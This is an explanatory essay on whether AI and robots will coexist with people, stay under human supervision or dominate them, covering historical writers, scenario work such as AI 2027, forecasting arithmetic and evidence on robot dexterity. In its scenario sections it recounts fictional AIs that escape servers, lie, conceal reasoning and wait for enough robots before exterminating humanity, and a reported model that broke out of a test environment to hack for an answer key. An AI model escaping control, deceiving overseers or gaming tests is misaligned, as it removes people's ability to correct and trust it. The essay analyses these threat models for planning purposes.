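# Robots, AI and the long-run future: are coexistence, human supervision or machine dominance more likely?

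## What do coexistence, supervision and dominance mean?

Since the nineteenth century, writers have asked what self-acting machines will mean for the people who build them. The question now concerns both artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that does mental work, and robots, which do physical work, because the two are developing together. Some forecasters expect people and machines to share a society. Others expect people to keep directing machines that do nearly all the labour, and still others expect the machines to end up in charge. It is often unclear whether forecasters with different expectations disagree, because they define their terms loosely and don't say when they expect these outcomes.

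An AI agent is a program that works towards a given goal through many steps with little human help, for instance by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks in places not designed for it, and a humanoid is one with a human shape. The arms that weld cars are also robots, but engineers have to arrange the factory around them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people across most mental work. Some definitions also cover physical work, which matters for robots. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which on a plain reading includes plumbing as well as accountancy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, quoted that definition in January 2026, when commentators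 were arguing over whether an existing model already met it. Cotra thought it did not, but also thought the term AGI was too easy to water down to be worth arguing over.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what the people it serves intend. Alignment alone does not determine who holds power, because a perfectly aligned system may serve a single dictator, and people may keep a badly aligned one in check by monitoring it closely.

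Coexistence is a lasting state in which people and largely autonomous machines both persist and neither can get rid of the other at will. Under human supervision, machines do most of the work, while people set the goals and can stop or correct them. Machine dominance is a state in which machines decide what happens and people cannot overrule them, whether or not the machines treat people well. Dominance may begin with a takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes. It may also develop gradually as people lose influence without anyone deciding that they should, or people may hand over power because they like the results. A severe and permanent loss of influence that leaves humanity unable to steer its own future is usually called disempowerment.

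### Three tests

Coexistence, supervision and dominance differ mostly in who can overrule whom when people and machines disagree. People can overrule a machine only if they could withstand the consequences, so a legal right to switch it off is not enough. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick (1997) gave two reasons why an off switch might be useless in practice. A country that shut down its automated defences would be vulnerable to an enemy that had not, and people already depend too heavily on a system like the Internet to do without it.

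Another test is who needs whom to survive. Cotra makes this more precise with the idea of a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died, starting with the chips, power plants and robots already in place. The AI systems would have to repair the grid and the buildings to stay switched on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Cotra's test depends on deployment as well as ability, so machines that could run a power plant but have no robots there to do it would fail.

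Machines could rule people while still depending on them to a greater or lesser degree, much as landlords once depended on peasants. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses a society in which an AI model makes every high-level decision and directs people with cameras and earpieces to do the manual jobs. Cotra suggests that thousands of such people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, since somebody has to be at the particular mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck. Lee also doubts that people would put up with the arrangement.

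The remaining test is who controls the resources, meaning energy, chips, land, factories, money and weapons. A party can control resources without owning them, as a parliament does when it taxes or seizes property. When the tests lead to different conclusions, the future is classified by who can overrule whom. Dependence and resources matter more for how long that future is likely to last, because a party that needs nobody and holds most of the wealth has little reason to keep accepting correction.

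### Four cases

A factory that robots run under human managers is a fairly secure form of human supervision. *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that draws on Bloomberg, reports that Samsung plans to fully or almost fully automate its plants by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents as foremen. Managers could still halt the line, the robots would still need people for power and spare parts, and shareholders would own both the plants and the robots. Supervision would become less secure if the firm's staff forgot how to run the plants any other way, because halting the line would then mean halting the business.

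A benevolent machine government is harder for most people to classify. Suppose machines write the laws and run the courts and hospitals, and do it well. Nobody is poor. The machines take complaints into account, but no vote or strike can remove them. This is dominance, even if it is pleasant. If a referendum could remove the machines, and they would comply, the arrangement would be human supervision, though daily life might be the same for a century. The difference shows only when people disagree with their government, so a long run of good treatment is weak evidence about who is in charge.

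In a trading society, people and AI systems both own property, make contracts and sue each other. Neither can easily get rid of the other, because each has enough wealth, force or legal protection to make an attack not worthwhile. This is coexistence. The two sides don't have to like each other, or even need each other much, but the balance of power between them has to hold. If the machines' share of the economy grew until people owned very little of it, people might come to depend on the machines' restraint. Coexistence would then have become dominance, even though no one had seized anything.

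Human extinction is the hardest outcome to classify because it could happen with or without machine dominance. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, leaving nobody dominant. If the machines could carry on alone, extinction would be the extreme form of machine dominance. People could also wipe themselves out with weapons that AI helped them design, even if no machine had ruled anyone. Nor does dominance require extinction. Cotra allows that a takeover need not kill everybody, and that AI systems might keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. A forecast of extinction therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast of dominance.

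### From Butler to Moravec

The idea that machines might govern people kindly is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, printed in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, applied the new theory of evolution to engines and clocks. Butler proposed that human use acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals, so people are breeding their own successors. He expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and probably to be better off for it. Because machines need people to build, fuel and mend them, he thought it reasonable to suppose that they would treat people kindly, as farmers, in his rosy account, treat their sheep.

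In Butler's argument, though, machines depend completely on people only until the machines develop reproductive organs of their own, and people have an interest in developing such organs. The letter ends by urging war to the death against every machine, and adds that if this is already impossible, human servitude has begun. It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant seriously. In the terms used above, the letter describes machine dominance that stays gentle as long as the machines need their subjects. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns this conjecture into a formal evolutionary model.

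The Czech playwright Karel Čapek also imagined robots that depend on people, but his are not kind to them. He wrote *R.U.R.* in 1920, and it opened in Prague early the next year, according to Seton Hill University's guide to the play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which also credits its worldwide success with making the word "robot" popular. In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the robots are made of artificial flesh. A company sells them as the cheapest possible workers, and its customers also use them as soldiers. They come to outnumber people, revolt, and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Then they discover that they cannot make more robots because the formula has burned. Eight million of them have died within the year, and in twenty years none will be left. They have dug up a billion tons of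 coal, they control every resource on Earth, and nobody can overrule them, but they are dying out because they killed people without asking whether they needed them. Čapek offers some hope at the end, when two robots learn to love. A play is not evidence about what will happen, but this one contains the objection that Cotra's test makes precise.

*Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reports that Warwick told a scientific meeting that a computer able to match some human thinking would exist within 50 years, and that an intelligent form of machine life could begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century. Warwick said it would be crazy to rule out that possibility. By March 1997, when his book *March of the Machines* appeared, he was predicting that the human reign would end "before long" and that people had to be ready for slavery, with human farms and perhaps human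 pets. The 1997 essay cites no new result that would explain the change of tone.

Its central argument is that people rule other animals through intelligence, not strength or speed, and that machines will become more intelligent than people and so rule them. This conclusion does not follow without an account of how the more intelligent side gains control. Warwick only sketched one, in which rival armies hand over their decisions to computers for fear of being slower than the enemy. Butler had made the same comparison with animals but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought people treated their animals well and expected machines to treat people the same way. Warwick told the 1995 meeting that people are not kind to less intelligent creatures and so cannot count on kindness from intelligent robots.

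Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was more cheerful than Warwick about machines surpassing humans. In a book that The Futurist (1999) reviewed, Moravec described intelligent machines as "children of our minds", heirs who would learn human skills and share human values. Moravec (1994) had already predicted in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that general-purpose "universal robots" would arrive between 2000 and 2010 with roughly the brainpower of a reptile, and would improve by a generation each decade until they reasoned like people in the 2030s.

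In the later part of his timetable, Moravec supposed that around 2050 robot companies would do all the work. Taxes on the companies would fund a state pension for people, and voters would have lowered its starting age towards birth. Robots would have no vote, and their makers would build the law into their motives, along with an instruction to act together against any company that broke it. This counts as supervision because people could overrule the productive economy, even though they would own little of it and need the machines for everything. The arrangement rests heavily on the assumption that engineers can make a superhuman mind that enjoys obeying. After 2100 it would survive on Earth, but companies that had lost their owners and former humans who had given up their bodies would redesign themselves as they pleased in space, where voters could not correct them. Moravec thought that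 people who stayed on slow Earth too long might routinely be absorbed by these neighbours.

### Dates and odds

Moravec thus predicted human supervision for one century and something close to machine dominance for a later one, and the two predictions are consistent. A prediction that people will stay in control, or that machines will rule, is incomplete without a time period. The period matters especially for coexistence, because the definition requires it to last. A society that looks like coexistence in 2060 may turn out to have been in transition to something else.

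Forecasters usually state their claims as probabilities. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things they rate at 10% will happen. For the date of an event, forecasters often give a median, the point by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, which puts the median inside a decade. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the first 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Lee's forecast has no mean because "never" can't be averaged with a number of years.

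The mean and median of survey answers can also differ widely. If five experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is nearly 14%, and a journalist may use either figure in a headline.

A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. For example, Cotra asks Lee to suppose that AI is already good enough to operate today's robot bodies, and they immediately turn to how many bodies there would be. Such forecasts are easy to misquote. Someone who gives self-sufficient AI a 50% chance by a certain date, and dominance a 10% chance if that happens, is giving only a 5% chance that both happen.

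### Machines in December 2026

AI software is currently well ahead of robot bodies. AI agents carry out long stretches of expert work with little help. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 of them at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Robots are plentiful, but most do only a narrow range of tasks. The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025. Vedomosti reports that most factory work by humanoids is still at the trial stage. One reason is that they are slow. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, humanoids load parts with a success rate above 98%, but each load takes them 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker. Homes are harder. The American company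 Figure says that its humanoids completed 56% of their trials at jobs such as folding towels and making beds in 30 houses new to them. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, compares this with 9% for a model that had not learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Tesla has started production of its Optimus humanoid, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that this year's units are staying inside the company for testing, and that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, still considers reliability a central obstacle.

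## What scenarios of the long-run future have been drawn up?

Scenario writers start from machines like these and ask where they could lead. A scenario describes a path to a possible future and need not include a probability. One common method is to pick two uncertain factors, combine two possible outcomes of each, and describe the four resulting worlds. Another is to tell a single dated story, step by step from the present.

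### Two factors, four worlds

The World Economic Forum often builds scenarios by combining two uncertain factors. Its *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses how fast AI will advance by 2030 and how ready workers will be for it. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios. In "Supercharged Progress", where both are high, many jobs disappear, but new occupations grow quickly, and some people make their living directing AI agents.

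The Forum's scenarios for robotics in 2031 combine different levels of technological innovation and societal acceptance, according to Asianet Newsable's *Robotics' Future Hinges on Tech Innovation, Public Trust* (2026). In "proven deployment", robots spread steadily through ports, warehouses and mines, where conditions are predictable, and the public comes to see them as dependable infrastructure. In "tech disillusionment", companies promise too much, people lose interest, funding falls, and robot use shrinks to industrial niches. In "integrated progress", technical breakthroughs reach a public that is ready for them, and robots also help in healthcare and construction, under shared oversight and with open evidence that they are safe. In "divided deployment", robots become highly autonomous, but a few companies and power blocs hold most of the data, computing power and supply chains.

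The Forum rates proven deployment and tech disillusionment the most likely of the four scenarios, and regards integrated progress as desirable but distant. Asianet Newsable's descriptions suggest that this is because neither of the two likeliest scenarios requires a breakthrough. Proven deployment extends what industrial robots already do in places arranged for them, and tech disillusionment requires only that the industry oversell its products. The other two scenarios need robots far more capable than today's within five years. Most factory humanoids are still on trial, so it is reasonable to consider those scenarios less likely by 2031. The same argument is much weaker for 2060, because there may have been several breakthroughs by then.

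The four combinations are not equally plausible, because the two factors affect each other. People trust robots partly because the robots work, and in the tech disillusionment scenario, technical disappointment destroys that trust. More seriously, a grid can contain only the futures that its factors allow for. People stay in charge in all four of the Forum's scenarios, though only a few of them do in divided deployment, because neither factor concerns whether the machines will accept correction. The absence of a takeover scenario is therefore no evidence that a takeover is unlikely.

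Some writers combine the two methods. The think tank CFG began its scenarios of advanced AI with a systematic procedure, then drafted them with help from outside experts and other scenario teams, including the team that wrote the best-known story with dated events.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to exceed human ability in everything. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, and Scott Alexander is a blogger. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*.

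The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. The first ending they reached was a disaster. They then wrote a more hopeful branch, and say in a note that this was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The two endings are not equally good as forecasts, because the team reached the first by writing what they expected to happen but chose the second in advance.

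The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that impress in demonstrations but are unreliable at work. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 is helping the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and in mid-2026 its government starts to merge the country's AI companies into one national effort. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it escaped and had a reason to. China steals Agent-2 in February.

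In March thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to build Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Even so, algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is no longer the main bottleneck. Much of Agent-3's reasoning happens in internal signals that people can't read, whereas earlier models reasoned in written text. During training Agent-3 fabricates less and less, but OpenBrain can't tell whether it has become more honest or just better at lying.

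The scenario branches later in 2027, when OpenBrain finds evidence that the next model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and those in charge must decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending they keep using it, for fear of losing to China. AI systems then direct a huge programme of robot building. As a precedent for its speed, TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) recounts that the United States went from building no bombers to building one an hour within three years during the Second World War. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* puts this in mid-2030 and says the AI does it to make room for solar panels and data centres. Unlike Čapek's robots, the AI waits because, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it could move against people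 only after automating enough of the economy to survive without them.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The government pools the country's computing power, outside researchers join the safety work, and the company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. It then builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every kind of mental work, which obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials. Alexander expects power to end up with a few dozen people at most, who would be too divided to be crushing dictators, and thinks "technofeudalism" is a fair description. This is human supervision because the committee can overrule the machines, but almost everyone else has about as little say as they would under a machine government.

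The whole story depends on the assumption that AI that speeds up AI research will quickly transform everything else. The essay "AI as Normal Technology" rejects this and expects decades of slow adoption under human control. The story also assumes that OpenBrain is well ahead of its American rivals. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead describes a race in which two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, which seemed more realistic by January 2026.

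### How the dates have moved

When the project began in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI would begin improving itself explosively was 2027. By the time the team published, his median had moved to 2028, but he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. His median could be later than the most likely year because he gave the years after 2027 more combined probability than 2027 itself.

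Kokotajlo's median forecast then moved later, to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. The median of his co-author Eli Lifland moved earlier by a similar amount. In July 2026, Kokotajlo put the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

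The team's latest revision, in August 2026, made the dates slightly earlier again. The AI Futures Project now estimates when the automated coder will arrive in three ways: from the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish, from AI companies' revenue, and from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

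The starting value is much less certain than this arithmetic suggests. A study by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 4. With the same doubling time, starting at 1.2 would delay the automated coder to about May 2029, and starting at 4 would bring it forward to about September 2027.

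The three methods gave similar dates, which the team finds somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they concede that they may have favoured values that confirmed what they already thought. They also say their dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown imposed by governments would not prove the forecasts wrong.

The team has also compared the story with events, and estimates that the world has moved at roughly 70 to 90% of the story's pace. The early 2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, held up well. The merger of China's AI companies, which the story places in mid-2026, does not seem to have happened. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments were doing better than he had expected and that alignment was going somewhat worse. He pointed to an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked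 another company while looking for an answer key, an incident more serious than any in the story's account of 2026.

In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published another scenario, *AI 2040*, this time as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, each able to check that the other is complying, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stays there while researchers work on alignment, and several countries have systems of similar strength. Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by then, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. *AI 2040* puts the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20%.

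### Tegmark's dozen

All these stories end by 2040. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, described twelve undated "aftermath" scenarios for the kinds of society that might follow the arrival of superintelligence or the failure to build it.

In five of Tegmark's scenarios, machines dominate and people cannot overrule them, even where they are content. The "benevolent dictator" runs the world well, divides it into sectors with different ways of life, and bans weapons and rival superintelligences everywhere. A "protector god" also looks after people, but hides so well that many doubt it exists and believe they are in control. The "zookeeper" keeps some people alive for its own purposes. "Conquerors" kill everyone. "Descendants" also replace humanity, but gently, and people come to regard them as worthy children, much as Moravec did.

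Only the "libertarian utopia" scenario clearly describes coexistence. Humans, machines and mixtures of the two own property and trade, and even a person who refuses all technology can live comfortably by renting land to robots. This lasts only while beings far more intelligent than humans respect humans' property rights and don't trick them into signing those rights away. The "enslaved god" scenario describes human supervision, in which people confine a superintelligence and use what it invents, for good or ill.

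The remaining five scenarios are harder to place. The "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence that prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as it can. People govern themselves but can never overrule it on that point. In the "egalitarian utopia", people share a world of abundance with uploads, which are human minds that run on computers. It counts as supervision if uploads are people, and perhaps as coexistence if they are machines. In "1984", a human surveillance state bans the research that would lead to superintelligence, and in "reversion", humanity gives up advanced technology. In "self-destruction", people wipe themselves out before they build a superintelligence.

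Five of Tegmark's twelve scenarios are forms of dominance, but that share isn't an estimate of how likely dominance is. Tegmark was exploring what might be possible or desirable, and he could have split any of the scenarios into several more.

The table classes the main scenarios by who can overrule whom at the end.

| Scenario | Horizon | Outcome | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven deployment (World Economic Forum) | 2031 | Supervision | Robots improve steadily where conditions are predictable |
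| Tech disillusionment (World Economic Forum) | 2031 | Supervision, with fewer robots | Broken promises drive away the public and investors |
| Integrated progress (World Economic Forum) | 2031 | Supervision, with shared oversight | Breakthroughs arrive when the public is ready for them |
| Divided deployment (World Economic Forum) | 2031 | Supervision by a few firms and states | Data, computing power and supply chains stay concentrated |
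| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2030 | Dominance by takeover, then extinction | People keep using a misaligned AI until it has enough robots |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | About 2030 | Supervision by a small committee | People shut the misaligned AI down in time and can read its successors' reasoning |
| *AI 2040* | 2040 | Supervision, spread across countries | The United States and China reach a deal that both can check |
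| Libertarian utopia (Tegmark) | None | Coexistence | Superintelligent machines respect property rights |
| Enslaved god (Tegmark) | None | Supervision | People can confine something far more intelligent than they are |
| Benevolent dictator (Tegmark) | None | Dominance | Its builders give it good goals before it takes charge |

### What a detailed story is worth

Lifland acknowledged the main weakness of dated stories in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague claims are more likely to turn out true, he said, and the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with so much detail in it. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

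0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Even a reader who finds every step convincing should expect the story to go wrong somewhere about two times in three. If each step has an 80% chance of happening, the chance of the whole story falls to 11%.

People tend to overlook that adding details to a scenario can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the break alone can't be less likely than the break together with an invasion. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving it a cause. *AI 2027* gives a cause for almost every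 event it describes, which may make its scenario seem more likely than it is.

The 35% applies to the whole story, however, and its ending may be more likely. For example, the race ending could still come about if China failed to steal Agent-2. If an ending needs only three of the ten steps and would follow from those three, its chance is 0.9³, or 73%, and other stories may also lead to it. The race ending needs at least an AI that can automate research, a misalignment that people miss or ignore, and enough robots for the AI to do without people. It is far from obvious that each of these is 90% likely, but critics should focus on them, because a mistaken date in the story would weaken the case for the ending much less.

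Dated stories also favour futures with dramatic events. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone seizing it, has few events to put dates on, so it suits this format poorly whether or not it is likely.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that officials should use forecasts of artificial general intelligence to structure scenarios, not as single best guesses. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, published their review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for situations that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would take a lot of preparation. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat advanced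 AI the same way, and to settle in advance which developments should change their plans, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. They also warn against planning only for the comfortable futures that seem most probable.

In their view, officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't help anyone choose. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change it. A scenario can help if it shows what would follow from each choice. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not escape human control if companies and countries keep racing, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under the *AI 2040* plan at roughly 15%. These estimates measure slightly different things, and both are one man's judgement, but together they give an official a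 reason to prefer one course to the other.

This defence is persuasive as far as preparation goes, and it doesn't require *AI 2027* to come true. But planners still need some estimate of probability. Budgets can't cover every alarming story, so someone has to decide which ones are plausible enough to pay for. Sarma and colleagues make such a decision when they largely assume that investment and progress in AI will continue. They don't develop a scenario of long stagnation, though they consider one possible. Defence planners can learn from past wars, but AGI has no precedent, as the RAND team acknowledges. A government choosing whether to prepare for a takeover or for disappointing robots therefore has to estimate the odds with very little history to go on.

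## How soon could robots do most physical work?

Part of those odds depends on robots, which analysts can at least count. Machines need people for as long as people mine the copper, build the power stations and repair the chip factories. That dependence gives machines a reason to keep people around, and it lets people resist without a war, by refusing to work. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI delays its attack until it has enough robots. If robots stay clumsy or scarce for fifty years, people would probably keep some hold over machines for about that long, however clever the software becomes.

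To do most physical work, robots would have to be both capable enough and numerous enough. A thousand highly capable robots couldn't run an economy, and neither could a billion that only vacuum. Ability depends mostly on research and training data, while numbers depend on factories and parts, so a breakthrough in one wouldn't make up for a shortfall in the other.

### What robots do reliably

In a 2026 review, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, rated autonomous robots on 14 tasks. For each task, the reviewers considered the best robot of any shape. They left out machines that follow a script or are operated remotely, and so excluded most industrial robots now in use.

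| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
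| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots do only four of the 14 tasks outside the laboratory, and three of those mainly involve moving around. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without doing harm, but it can't pick up a glass with an error that large. The fourth task is warehouse picking, where Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Epoch's interviews with roboticists suggest that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. However, Vulcan works in an area closed to people, can barely move from its spot, and calls for a human when it can't handle an item.

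Machines that had to look after themselves would need robots for mining, building and repair. Mining is the furthest along, with thousands of driverless Caterpillar and Komatsu trucks hauling loads at remote sites with little human oversight. Construction is much harder to automate because the site keeps changing, and robots there mostly do single steps such as bricklaying or surveying. The task on Epoch's list closest to data-centre repair is connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, which no robot had attempted in full. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability, but those sockets are easier to reach than the ones inside a computer.

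Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can make up for some of this by working longer. In a 20-hour day, a robot working at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, a little less than a normal shift. A robot working at a tenth of human speed does two hours of human work in the same time.

Epoch's reviewers see a bigger obstacle in transfer, their term for handling new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot doing the task it practised, in the place where it practised. That is enough for a warehouse, where the owner can arrange the shelves to suit the robot, but a robot that needed retraining for each bathroom would be useless as a plumber.

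### The dexterity objection

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the public has been watching robots' legs when it should have been watching their hands. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, he grants that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but says they still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Reliable hands matter in nearly every manual job, and how well a robot runs or jumps is poor evidence of how well it can use its hands.

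Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba vacuum maker iRobot, is even more pessimistic. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous no matter how many billions companies spend on training them. Companies train them largely on video of people at work, which doesn't capture what a hand feels. Cosima du Pasquier, whose start-up works on a sense of touch for robots, told a humanoid conference covered by Fortune (2025) that much of the research is still to be done.

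It isn't clear how much touch a robot needs. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has shown a robot putting a key into a lock and turning it, apparently without sensing force. That counts against the strongest form of Brooks's claim. But the robot took about five times as long as a person, nobody showed it opening an unfamiliar lock, and the success rate averaged about 52% across the company's set of similarly difficult tasks. A robot may be able to do a delicate job once with only vision and practice, but may need touch to do it reliably.

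The best evidence for optimism comes from robot foundation models. Engineers train these models on broad data, such as images, text, simulations and recordings of many robots, then adapt them to particular tasks. The Toyota Research Institute compared one with models trained for a single task, in 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task. A Physical Intelligence model trained on data from about 104 homes tidied unfamiliar homes almost as well as a model trained in the test homes themselves. Figure's home trials also suggest that learning from recordings of people helps robots cope with unfamiliar places.

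These results weaken the concern about transfer more than the concern about dexterity. Towels and bedclothes tolerate imprecise handling, and a badly folded towel is still usable. Robots already fold uniform items commercially. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Jeans are harder, and Physical Intelligence reports 75% success on them. Delo's *Roboti bodo korenito spremenili gospodarstvo* says that robots can still barely fold bed linen, even though large language models may have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859.

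### A vote in Hangzhou

In October 2025, roboticists at a conference in Hangzhou, China, debated whether humanoids will take over most work. *Advancing the Human–Robot Frontiers Through Global Collaboration* (Han, Guo and Wang, 2026) reports that the conference had 8,004 registered participants, more than half of them students. Robohub, a robotics news site, had announced the motion beforehand as humanoids "will soon replace most human workers". *Humanoids will soon replace most human workers* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an account of the debate, appeared in Science Robotics in May 2026, and press reports of it take "soon" to mean by 2050.

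The audience voted no before the debate and by a larger margin after it. Nautilus reports that 80% of 3,000 people voted no, while Galileo's *I robot umanoidi non ci possono rubare, ancora, il lavoro* reports that about 90% of researchers did. The figures may differ because the lower one comes from the first vote and the higher one from the second.

Huichan Zhao of Tsinghua University said that humanoids cost too much and wear out too soon for mass use, and that one humanoid can rarely do several different jobs as a person can. Yu Sun of the University of Toronto expected them to keep struggling to understand complicated situations and make decisions in them. AI software has improved so much since they spoke that Sun's objection now looks weaker than Zhao's, though some of that improvement is in tasks like proving theorems, which is very different from judging whether a scaffold is safe.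 Other speakers, according to Gestión's *¿Pueden los robots humanoides reemplazar a los humanos para 2050?*, thought AI-driven robots would take over most work tasks and free people for more meaningful activities, but doubted that such robots should imitate people at all.

Andra Keay of Silicon Valley Robotics, an industry group, expects humanoids to create jobs because cars, telephones and computers all arrived without a lasting rise in American unemployment. This may well be right, but it doesn't bear on whether machines will need people. If robots did all the mining, building and repairing, and the former miners worked as therapists and baristas, unemployment would be low and machines could still operate without people.

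The vote is therefore weaker evidence about physical ability than its margin suggests. People could have voted no because they doubted the robots' hands or price, or because they expect useful robots to have wheels. Some suspect that roboticists share a blind spot, but Goldberg replies that they work with robots every day and know what the machines can't do. That experience makes them good judges of robots in 2025, but it gives them less of an advantage in forecasting 25 years ahead, particularly if AI takes over much of the research.

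Robot makers give shorter timelines. CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?* reports that Chinese industry leaders at the Boao Forum in March 2026 expected a breakthrough to mass adoption in two to about ten years. They have a commercial interest in optimistic forecasts, but they also named durability and dexterity among the problems still to solve.

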